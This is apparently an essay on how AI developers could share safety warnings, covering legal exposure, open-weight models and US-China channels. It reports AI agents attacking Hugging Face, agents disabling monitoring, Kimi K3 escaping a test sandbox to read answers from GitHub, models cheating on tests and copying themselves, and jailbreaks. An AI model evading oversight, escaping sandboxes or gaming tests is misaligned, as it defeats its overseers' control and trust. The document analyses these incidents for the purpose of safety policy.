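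Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to maintain because a firm can speed up without its rival noticing. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and each firm's progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that breaks its restraint can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the race into a contest over who will give up first.

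Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found an even stronger benefit from openness. In an illustrative version of the model, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research would extend this to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would choose the slower pace. But Gan points out that real publication is late and incomplete, and also reaches foreign rivals. Private warnings reveal far less than the model requires, so they would not slow the labs by themselves.

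More practically, Alder can warn Birch without explaining its method. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which, if rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A warning that includes the training method could help it catch up, while a test and a list of security precautions would help much less.

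Leaving the method out of a warning works less well for a new hacking ability than for a fault such as hidden software errors, because just knowing that a model has the ability is valuable to a competitor. An exchange could partly hide this by sending out tests for dangerous abilities on fixed dates, including tests that no model has yet passed. Competitors would know what to check, but not whether another developer's model had passed. However, an urgent finding might have to wait for the next round, and if the exchange sent the test early, competitors could guess why.

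### Data that would decide between the views

Gordon and colleagues, like Gal-Or and Ghose, wanted better data on what members of information-sharing organisations contribute. For AI, the most useful figure would be the number of serious faults that each company found but did not share. Without it, nobody can distinguish a company that withholds warnings from one that has nothing to report. An auditor could compare companies' internal records with what they shared, then publish combined figures.

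The competing explanations predict different patterns in those records:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Companies free-ride | A few members send most of the warnings, and recipients cut their own searches for similar faults |
| Sharing encourages more sharing | Members send more after receiving more, and increase their own safety work |
| Legal exposure keeps companies quiet | Reports about members' own models rise after they gain legal protection, while exchanges of jailbreaks change little |
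| Companies fear losing their lead | Members share incidents promptly but hold back findings about unreleased models |
| Warnings make rivals race harder | Recipients shorten safety testing after learning of a rival's new ability, but not after learning of an incident |

With only six companies, one unusual member could produce any of these patterns, so auditors would need to follow individual warnings as well as totals. For each warning, they could record how much safety testing the recipient had planned before receiving it and how much it did before its next release. If companies repeatedly cut their tests after learning what a rival's model could do, the exchange should stop circulating that kind of finding, even if its members found it useful.

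## Whether firms can be candid when reports can be used against them

In the worked example of Alder and Birch, legal exposure cost Alder more than its lost lead and damaged reputation combined. The details that help a rival's engineers look for the same fault also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case. Once the company is publicly traded, short-sellers, who profit when its share price falls, can use them too.

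Supporters of confidentiality argue that staff write less down when reports can be used against their company. Supporters of disclosure reply that people harmed by an AI system have a right to know what happened and to seek compensation, and that the public is bearing risks it never agreed to. They also doubt that a company will fix a fault if nobody outside can hold the company responsible for it.

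### Lawsuits and investigations in late 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of the 80 incidents cited in the complaint counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but the orders and the forfeited profits are probably the bigger threat.

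OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents to the attorney general's office as cases in which it had lost control of its agents during testing. Nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites an October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research published a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers would want to know about both findings, but a company lawyer who reads the complaint may well hesitate before approving the publication of similar findings.

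Silence is risky too, because Bonta criticizes OpenAI for secrecy. His complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

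Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and plans to subpoena other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Congressional committees can also demand documents, and they do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege.

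A stock-market listing adds a duty to disclose. Anthropic filed for one in October, and American law makes a company liable to people who buy its new shares if its filing leaves out an important fact, even by honest mistake. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was already listed when Google found a flaw in 2018 that had exposed private data of users of its social network, Google+. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google kept quiet, and Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. After a newspaper revealed both the flaw and the memo, shareholders sued, and Alphabet paid $350 million to settle. The frank memo helped the shareholders' case, but Alphabet's real mistake was hiding the flaw.

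### Evidence that companies write less

No public evidence yet shows that the lawsuits or investigations of 2026 changed what an AI developer wrote down or told a rival. On 16 September OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Bonta announced his formal investigation the same month, but the timing does not show that one caused the other. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited the White House accord when it gave four evaluators deep access in the week of the lawsuit.

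The redacted messages to outsiders are more suggestive. The complaint says they contained only "high-level descriptions" of selected incidents. If so, OpenAI was telling outsiders little even before California sued, though that description comes from its opponent in the case. OpenAI also did not report its agents' attack on RubyGems to the European Union's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about what the law requires may be partly responsible, which is a different problem from fear of a lawsuit.

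Better evidence comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to put security recommendations in writing. The lawyers also restrict who inside the company may see the findings, and often refuse to give documents to insurers or regulators. The interviews show that fear of litigation changes what companies write, though they cannot show how many breaches resulted. AI developers work under the same rules of evidence and would have the same reason to limit what they write down and share.

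### What keeps a written account inside the company

In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Alder's engineer may have written in her note that the company should have noticed the hidden faults months earlier. That sentence would help Birch see how easy the problem is to miss, but it would help a plaintiff even more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the California case could produce "a fuller accounting" of what happened. But OpenAI's competitors might not see that account, because courts often order the parties to keep such documents confidential. If the case settles early, Bonta's lawyers might not see it either.

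Companies can withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice, and material prepared for a lawsuit. This protection, called privilege, covers the documents but not the underlying facts. A company usually loses privilege over its lawyers' advice if it shows that advice to an outsider. Companies defending the same lawsuit can often share documents without losing privilege, but AI developers can't do so just because they have an engineering problem in common.

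Even a report written under a lawyer's direction may not be privileged. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers oversaw an investigation by a security firm. A court ordered the bank to hand the report to its customers' lawyers, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The retailer Target had done better after its 2013 breach by running two investigations, one for its lawyers and one to find out what had happened. Alder could do the same and send Birch the second account. That account would not be privileged, so Alder would lose no legal protection by sending it, though doing so could still make more copies available to a plaintiff.

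Trade secrets are easier to manage. A company that takes reasonable care to protect a secret keeps its legal rights in it, and a confidentiality agreement with each recipient normally counts as reasonable care. But Alder still worries about what Birch's engineers will do with what they remember.

Evaluators' confidentiality agreements and developers' promises to customers can both prevent a warning from being shared. A subpoena usually overrides these commitments, so the FTC's plan to approach other organisations could affect evaluators. A developer that expects a regulator to obtain an evaluator's notes may show the evaluator less, although no evaluator has publicly said that this has happened.

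Official secrecy is a problem mainly for findings about weapons. If a government tests a model using classified knowledge, the developer may learn that the model failed without being allowed to tell competitors why. In 2025 the US nuclear weapons agency partly avoided this by giving Anthropic's engineers a list of warning signs they were permitted to see, while keeping the underlying weapons knowledge secret. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations, and said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum.

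### Three kinds of legal protection

Lawmakers and courts have tried to protect candid reports without protecting everything a company does. The table compares a court ruling on nuclear safety reports, a law on medical errors, and the safe harbours that researchers have proposed for AI.

| Protection | What it covers | What stays exposed | Who pays for the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Critical Mass* ruling, 1992 | The government's copy of a report, against requests from the public | The company's own copy, if a court orders its release | Journalists, researchers and neighbours of the plant |
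| Patient Safety Act, 2005 | Safety analysis, in almost all legal proceedings | Medical records and other ordinary documents | Injured patients, who must find out the causes for themselves |
| Proposed AI safe harbours | Either the report or the company, depending on the design | Not yet settled | People harmed by AI, if the protection cancels their claims |

#### The nuclear reports in *Critical Mass*

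INPO, the nuclear utilities' inspection body, relies on candid comments from employees for its reports on events at plants. It voluntarily gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on condition that the commission keep them confidential. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Courts at first had to decide, among other things, whether releasing the reports would lower the quality of future ones.

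In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted a simpler rule by seven votes to four. Under this rule, the government can withhold commercial information that a company gave it voluntarily if the company would not normally make it public. The court did not need proof that publicity would make employees less candid, so the ruling is not evidence that it would. The four dissenters thought the rule conflicted with the Freedom of Information Act's main purpose, disclosure, and ignored what kind of information the public was asking for.

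The Supreme Court has since dropped the distinction between voluntary and compulsory reports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the government can withhold commercial information at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised, openly or by implication, to do the same. INPO's reports were confidential even though every nuclear utility could read them, so Alder could probably share its note with Birch and a federal agency under confidentiality agreements without making it available to journalists. But the ruling would not help Alder in a lawsuit, because a plaintiff would ask Alder for the note directly.

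#### The Patient Safety Act

Congress went further for hospitals, where the Institute of Medicine had estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year nationwide. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an independent, government-approved organisation that looks for patterns across several hospitals. Patients' lawyers cannot obtain the analysis or use it in court, and anyone who wrongly discloses it can be fined. The Act makes a narrow exception for evidence of a crime. It does not protect the patient's medical record or anything else the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system.

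Courts have disagreed about which records the federal Act protects. Kentucky's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold an incident report that state rules required it to create, though it softened that position two years later. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the Act did not override that right. But in 2024 a federal appeals court decided that a document can keep its protection even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose.

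These cases matter for AI because the laws requiring reports are expanding. If Alder wrote one document both to satisfy California's rules and to warn Birch, a court might decide that none of it was protected. Alder would be safer writing two documents, one to give the state the required facts and one to explain the fault to other developers.

In 2019 the US health department's inspector general reported that 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. This is the hospitals' own opinion and does not show that fewer patients were harmed.

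#### Safe harbours for AI

Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. To discourage companies from joining for the protection and then contributing nothing, they also suggest a bond that each developer would pay in advance and get back gradually if it participated in good faith.

A safe harbour could bar anyone from using the report as evidence, or it could bar anyone from punishing the company for the failure it reports. The difference is large for victims. In the worked example, legal protection reduced Alder's exposure by $80 million, some of which would otherwise have gone to people its models had harmed. If only the report is protected, victims can still sue using other evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing, with liability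 for severe harm as the backstop and no blanket safe harbour. This is a good argument against excusing the failure, particularly while regulators have few other ways to punish a developer. Aviation's immunity likewise excludes accidents and deliberate violations.

A promise from the FTC would not bind California or a private plaintiff, so only Congress could give developers a single national rule. To do that, it would have to override state law.

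### Protecting the analysis but not the facts

A narrower compromise would let courts and the public see what happened but prevent plaintiffs from using the company's later explanation of why. The US National Transportation Safety Board already works this way. It publishes its analysis of each crash, so other airlines can learn from it, but nobody can use that analysis as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Plaintiffs can use the investigators' factual reports, and the main cost of the arrangement is that they have to pay their own experts to interpret them.

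OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a good test for this rule. The facts would include the logs, the dates of the alerts, and the advice on 27 June that the security test could continue. California could still use all of them to argue that the attack was foreseeable. The analysis would include OpenAI's later explanation of why its staff misunderstood the warnings, and its advice on what other developers should check. OpenAI could have sent competitors a rough analysis in July, including guesses that might prove wrong, with less fear that they would be used against it in court. Its public statement that month left out the agents' messages to one another. The rule would have helped only if OpenAI left them out because of legal caution, and it may not have understood the messages yet.

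Some sentences would be hard to classify, such as "The staff let the test continue because they thought the messages were harmless", which combines an event with an explanation. What the staff believed on 27 June is also a fact, and it helps determine whether they were careless. The rule would therefore have to let plaintiffs question the staff about it under oath, whatever the protected analysis contained.

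The October finding that agents could disable monitoring is a harder case because it did not explain a past incident, and Bonta can use it to argue that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. If the rule covered such findings, a company could warn its rivals about a danger, do nothing about it and then keep the warning out of court. The rule should not cover them, even though this may discourage some early warnings.

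The protection should also continue after publication. If companies could protect frank admissions, like those in OpenAI's technical report, only by keeping them confidential, they would probably publish fewer of them. A company should have to file a full factual account first, so that it cannot hide an awkward fact by putting it in the analysis.

An auditor already comparing companies' internal records with what they shared could also test this rule over two years by checking what the companies had disclosed as fact. The rule is working if companies share more analyses of their own failures than before, and if recipients use them to find faults that the public accounts had not led them to. It is failing if the auditor keeps finding important facts only in the protected files. If companies share no more analyses than before, fear of lawsuits was probably not what had kept them quiet, and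 lawmakers should let the protection expire.

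## Whether warnings would reach open-weight developers and firms outside the industry bodies

Protecting frank reports from lawsuits would help companies that already exchange them, but developers outside the exchange would still need another way to learn about faults. Many of these developers release open-weight models, which other companies copy, alter and run, so a warning that reaches the developer may never reach the people using its model.

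### Who is outside

The table shows where 13 leading developers stood in late 2026, except for the European column, which uses the European Commission's list of signatories from August 2025.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | EU code, safety chapter | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Member | No | Signed | Closed |
| Anthropic | Member | Signed | Signed | Closed |
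| Google | Member | Signed | Signed | Both |
| Meta | Member | Signed | No | Both |
| Microsoft | Member | No | Signed | Both |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed | Signed | Both |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Signed | Signed | Both |
| Nvidia | No | Signed | No | Mainly open |
| Mistral (France) | No | No | Signed | Both |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | No | Signed | Both |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | Mainly open |
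| Moonshot (China) | No | No | No | Mainly open |
| Xiaomi (China) | No | No | No | Mainly open |

xAI signed the European chapter before it became part of SpaceX. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incidents with other companies.

Some developers outside the industry bodies have other links to their competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* describes a group, including Mistral, that will develop open models jointly. Its first project is a base model that other developers can adapt for their products. A fault in that model could appear in many products, so the coalition would be a natural route for warnings, although its purpose is to build models. Mistral also signed a joint text in Paris in November 2026 with six other companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The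 developers agreed to give notice of known risks, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

A developer also needs to know where to send a warning. Companies that sign the European safety chapter promise to give outsiders a clear channel for reporting incidents. Meta, Nvidia and Xiaomi have not signed it, though they do take reports of ordinary software flaws. If a warning about reward design were sent that way, the security team could fail to pass it on, as happened with Alder's warning to Birch. Z.ai, another Chinese open-weight developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had a named incident commander, staff on duty around the clock and contacts at government agencies. However, there appears to be no public directory of incident contacts that a competitor could use to reach those staff.

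### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Z.ai also said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. This protects customers who use the model on Z.ai's computers but doesn't change downloaded copies. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to investigate the July attack, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If Hugging Face ran its own copy, Z.ai had no way of knowing that the investigators depended on it, so it could not have warned them about a fault.

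Even when an open-weight developer belongs to the Forum, warnings may not reach the people running its models. Meta, for example, is a member and has released its Llama models with open weights. If another member privately told Meta about a fault that Llama shares, Meta could correct its next model, but the people running the old one would also need to know, and telling thousands of them would make a confidential warning public. The Forum needs a rule on when a member may warn its own users.

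Many of those users are small companies. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate from the investment firm A16Z that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It also says a British ban on these models would most hurt firms that cannot afford the largest American labs' fees. These firms probably can't afford many safety engineers.

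### One warning on its way to a clinic

Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose model learned to hide software faults, suspects that an open-weight model from a company called Cedar does the same. Alder can download the model and compare its fault reports with its programs. Alder can also examine the model's internal workings, which a closed competitor would be unlikely to allow. Alder finds that the model does hide faults and tells Cedar, which retrains it and publishes a second version a month later.

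Cedar does not control whether others adopt the repaired second version. Several hosting companies run the first version for their customers. They can switch, but some customers have built products around its exact behaviour and ask to keep it. A small company called Fern has trained the first version further to write software for clinics. To adopt the repair, Fern has to repeat that training on the second version and test the result. The clinics have never heard of Cedar and depend on Fern to warn them.

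As an invented example, suppose half the model's users reach it through hosts, and 90 per cent of them move to the new version. The other half use adapted versions. Companies like Fern rebuild their products for 30 per cent of this second group, and 80 per cent of the users offered an update install it. In total, 57 per cent of users get the repair. Moving all the hosts' users to the new version would raise this to 62 per cent, while rebuilding products for 60 per cent of the second group would raise it to 69 per cent. A scheme that reaches only the original developer and the large hosts would miss the larger gain.

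Fern may also be able to protect its customers without retraining. The security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that a model's controls are in its harness, the software that determines what the model does and how. Fern could add a program that tests the model's code independently and compares the results with its fault reports. A warning should therefore include a workaround, because many recipients won't be able to repair the model itself.

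### The test of Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. On 6 August an American research firm, Frontier Security, announced that the model had left its test environment. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) describes what happened. Frontier had used Inspect, free test software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The test environment blocked most websites but allowed a few that supply software packages, including GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Kimi K3 explored the network, found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the test's files and read the answers.

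Frontier and the institute disagree about whose mistake this was. Frontier says it used Inspect's default settings and gave the institute details privately. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the institute told Bloomberg that the tool had no inherent vulnerability, that Frontier's configuration caused the problem, and that Frontier had offered no evidence. If the default settings leave GitHub open, everyone who uses Inspect needs a warning to check their tests. If Frontier opened the connection itself, far fewer testers are likely to have the problem.

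It is unclear how Moonshot learned of the test. Neither Bloomberg's report nor 每日经济新闻 mentions Frontier warning Moonshot before the announcement. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, and later declined to comment to 每日经济新闻. It presumably found out when reporters contacted it, if not earlier. It has not publicly said whether it changed anything as a result.

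Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the missing safeguards made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The test is weak evidence for that, since the model used an ordinary command over an open connection. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British-American study, found that the model performed well below the best models. It scored 32.2 per cent on a test of exploiting browser flaws, compared with 76.2 per cent for the leading American model. But it completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

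That assessment came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. On 21 July, the institute had reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent of cases. General warnings were therefore public while Moonshot could still have held the weights back. Warnings are most valuable to an open-weight developer before release, because it cannot undo the release afterwards.

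Moonshot already knew about the general danger. It wrote in its technical report of 27 July that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may cheat to earn rewards. Early experiments in conventional test environments had caused repeated crashes, so Moonshot moved its agents into better-isolated virtual machines. Western testers could have learned from this account, which came out ten days before Frontier's announcement. Members of an exchange that excluded Moonshot would also miss what the company could teach them.

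Errors in public records can lead developers to ask the wrong organization about an incident. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, places the tests in the UK. The software was British, but the institute took no part in the tests. A developer who relied on the entry might ask the institute for details that only Frontier had.

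### A small circle or a wide warning

The case for a small circle is strongest when a warning contains a working attack. After a closed developer has repaired its model, publishing the attack does little harm to its customers. Old copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them. Details about a closed model's hacking ability may also soon apply to an open one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's view that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.)

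Schneier thinks it is too late for such control. He argues that smaller open models with a sophisticated harness can match the leading ones, and that a Czech company, Aisle, has reproduced the flaw-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos this way. But reproducing a known result is usually easier than achieving it first. The joint assessment also found a wide gap on the hardest browser test, where Kimi K3 succeeded in none of 41 tasks and the best American model averaged 20. Schneier could reply that a better harness would narrow the gap, but keeping the method private may still give defenders some time.

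Sharing a warning only within a small group can leave other companies unprepared. In June 2017, Google's researchers privately told Intel, AMD and Arm about serious flaws in their processors, later known as Spectre and Meltdown. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had time to prepare their cloud services before the news broke in January 2018. The group kept the flaws secret for about seven months, which is good evidence that containment can work, but many smaller cloud companies learned about them with the public and had to protect their customers in a hurry.

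Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access to AI models is already making software harder to secure. Unequal access to warnings would add to the problem and give the Forum's members another advantage over smaller competitors.

Secrecy is sometimes less useful for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can train away many of the safeguards. Hiding a jailbreak therefore protects little unless it also works on closed models, which it may well do. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used open-weight models to find strings of apparent gibberish that defeated safeguards, and the strings also worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

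A fault like Cedar's can cause harm without an attacker, so Alder should publish the symptom and the test as soon as possible. But if a hidden instruction on a web page could take over an agent, secrecy would protect the agent's users while hosts prepared a defence. In that case, Alder could tell the hosts first, wait a few weeks and then warn everyone.

### How a warning could travel further

As of 10 September, the Frontier Model Forum had added nothing to its news list since the February update that announced its planned pilot with non-members. The pilot could bring in SpaceX, Mistral or Moonshot, but hosts and companies like Fern would remain outside. The Forum also wants to give the wider AI safety field access to tools that are too sensitive to publish, which may do more for those left out of the pilot.

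A public advisory can be useful without describing an attack method, as Frontier's advice after the Kimi test shows. The firm recommends blocking network access by default, allowing as few connections as possible, and checking what a model did as well as its final answer, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Any developer can follow this advice, and it gives attackers almost no help.

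Coordinated disclosure extends the software industry's practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT would output some of its training data if a user told it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open-weight models they had studied.

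When a flaw affects dozens of models, whoever finds it may not know everyone to warn. A coordinator could keep a contact list, notify each developer and host, and set a single publication date. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon has long done this for ordinary software. AI developers may need more than 90 days if the repair requires retraining, but a fixed date would keep the slowest developer from delaying everyone else's warning.

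The coordinator would also need better records of who runs each model. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, has an entry for an older Moonshot model that failed 6 of 58 checks for control codes that can disrupt other software. The entry lists Moonshot as the developer and Together AI as the host. The coordinator could contact both, but would still have to find the model's other hosts.

Hugging Face could relay warnings about an open-weight model to developers who have adapted it. People who upload an adapted model to the platform can record which model they started from, so Hugging Face can list many of the models adapted from any given one. GitHub uses similar records for ordinary software to alert projects automatically when a component they depend on has a security flaw.

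Companies that run models for customers could reach even more people with warnings when a model is very large. Clark gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which at half a byte each take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Most users will therefore probably rent access from a host, which knows who its customers are. Users of small models are harder to reach because they can run the models on a laptop and pass copies around without anyone keeping a record.

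Hosts may not want to alarm paying customers, and some uploaders won't say which model they adapted. A host could agree in advance to forward every advisory from the coordinator, within two days, to anyone who had used the affected model in the previous three months. The host would not need to judge the warning or know how to fix the fault.

### Signs that a warning has arrived

Anyone can check whether an open-weight developer has fixed a fault by downloading the new version and repeating the test, whereas outsiders often have to take a closed developer's word. The coordinator could test Cedar's new version this way, and then the 100 most popular adaptations of the model. If Cedar's version passed but most of the adaptations still failed three months later, that would probably mean that the warning had stopped at Cedar or that companies like Fern had received it and not acted.

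To tell these apart, the coordinator would need a dated acknowledgement from each company. Hosts could report what share of their customers' use had moved to the repaired version. In the Kimi K3 case, a tester could give Moonshot's next model the same task with GitHub left open. Better behaviour would be encouraging, but the model might only have learned to recognise that test. The tester should therefore also try an unfamiliar task with a different website left open.

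## Whether American and Chinese developers would warn each other

The Chinese developer Moonshot may have learned from reporters that an American firm had caught Moonshot's model cheating in a test. American and Chinese developers have no established private way to warn each other. Since September 2026, their governments have been trying to set up their own channel for serious incidents.

### The incident channel and the November exchange

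After President Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations. Later that month, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

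ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House, which calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), promised to hold the next exchange by November, while Beijing promised to hold it in November.

Officials have since described the plan differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). According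 to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the talks were likely to lean towards trade questions such as export controls, because trade negotiators were coordinating them. Those negotiators meet often, but few of them could judge a technical warning about how a company trains its models.

The November exchange produced few publicly visible results. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to an official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks. The account does not mention the incident channel.

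Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without giving details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included that agreement. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working or that officials had held a separate November round. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

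### What each government would need to know first

The US and Chinese governments can only pass on warnings they receive. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably hire technical staff for the job.

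American reporting rules still have gaps. Even California's law did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. China has required operators of computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, within an hour if they run critical infrastructure. Those rules would probably apply if an AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, but probably not if a model hid faults from its developer during training.

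Going through two governments also makes the route longer. It replaces one act of sending with three, so the invented six-step example becomes eight steps, and the share of warnings that get through falls from about 26 per cent to about 17 per cent.

The experts VOA interviewed described a channel for emergencies. Triolo expected a notification when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A channel limited to such cases might stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent's actions for a deliberate attack. But it would carry hardly any reports of near misses, and developers would learn from it only if their own government passed the lessons on.

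### Routes that need no treaty

American and Chinese developers already share a lot of information by publishing it. Chinese developers can read the system cards in which American companies describe a new model's tests and failures, and American developers can read Moonshot's account of its agents crashing conventional test environments.

Outsiders can learn more from open-weight releases, because anyone can test the model itself. In September 2025 the NIST centre that tests AI models published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. DeepSeek could have used the evaluation as a free safety test. But the US government presented the results as a reason to avoid Chinese AI, which is unlikely to have encouraged DeepSeek to reply.

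Chinese researchers have a harder time testing American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. They mostly work with American models that they can download. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported telling Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to copy themselves onto a computer. Llama succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen in 90 per cent.

Senior scientists from both countries have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving its developers. Because most participants are academics, they can agree on what to look for but seldom know what companies have recently found.

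Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to those of their American rivals. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. Z.ai had already joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in signing an international pledge in Seoul that May, which mentions working towards information sharing. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks that resembles the ones American developers use. Shared terms make a warning easier to understand, but none of these documents calls for companies to send warnings abroad.

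### Cases where a finding changed something

The clearest case comes from ordinary software, where an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs worldwide, in November 2021. He told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, and Apache released a fix the following month. China's industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

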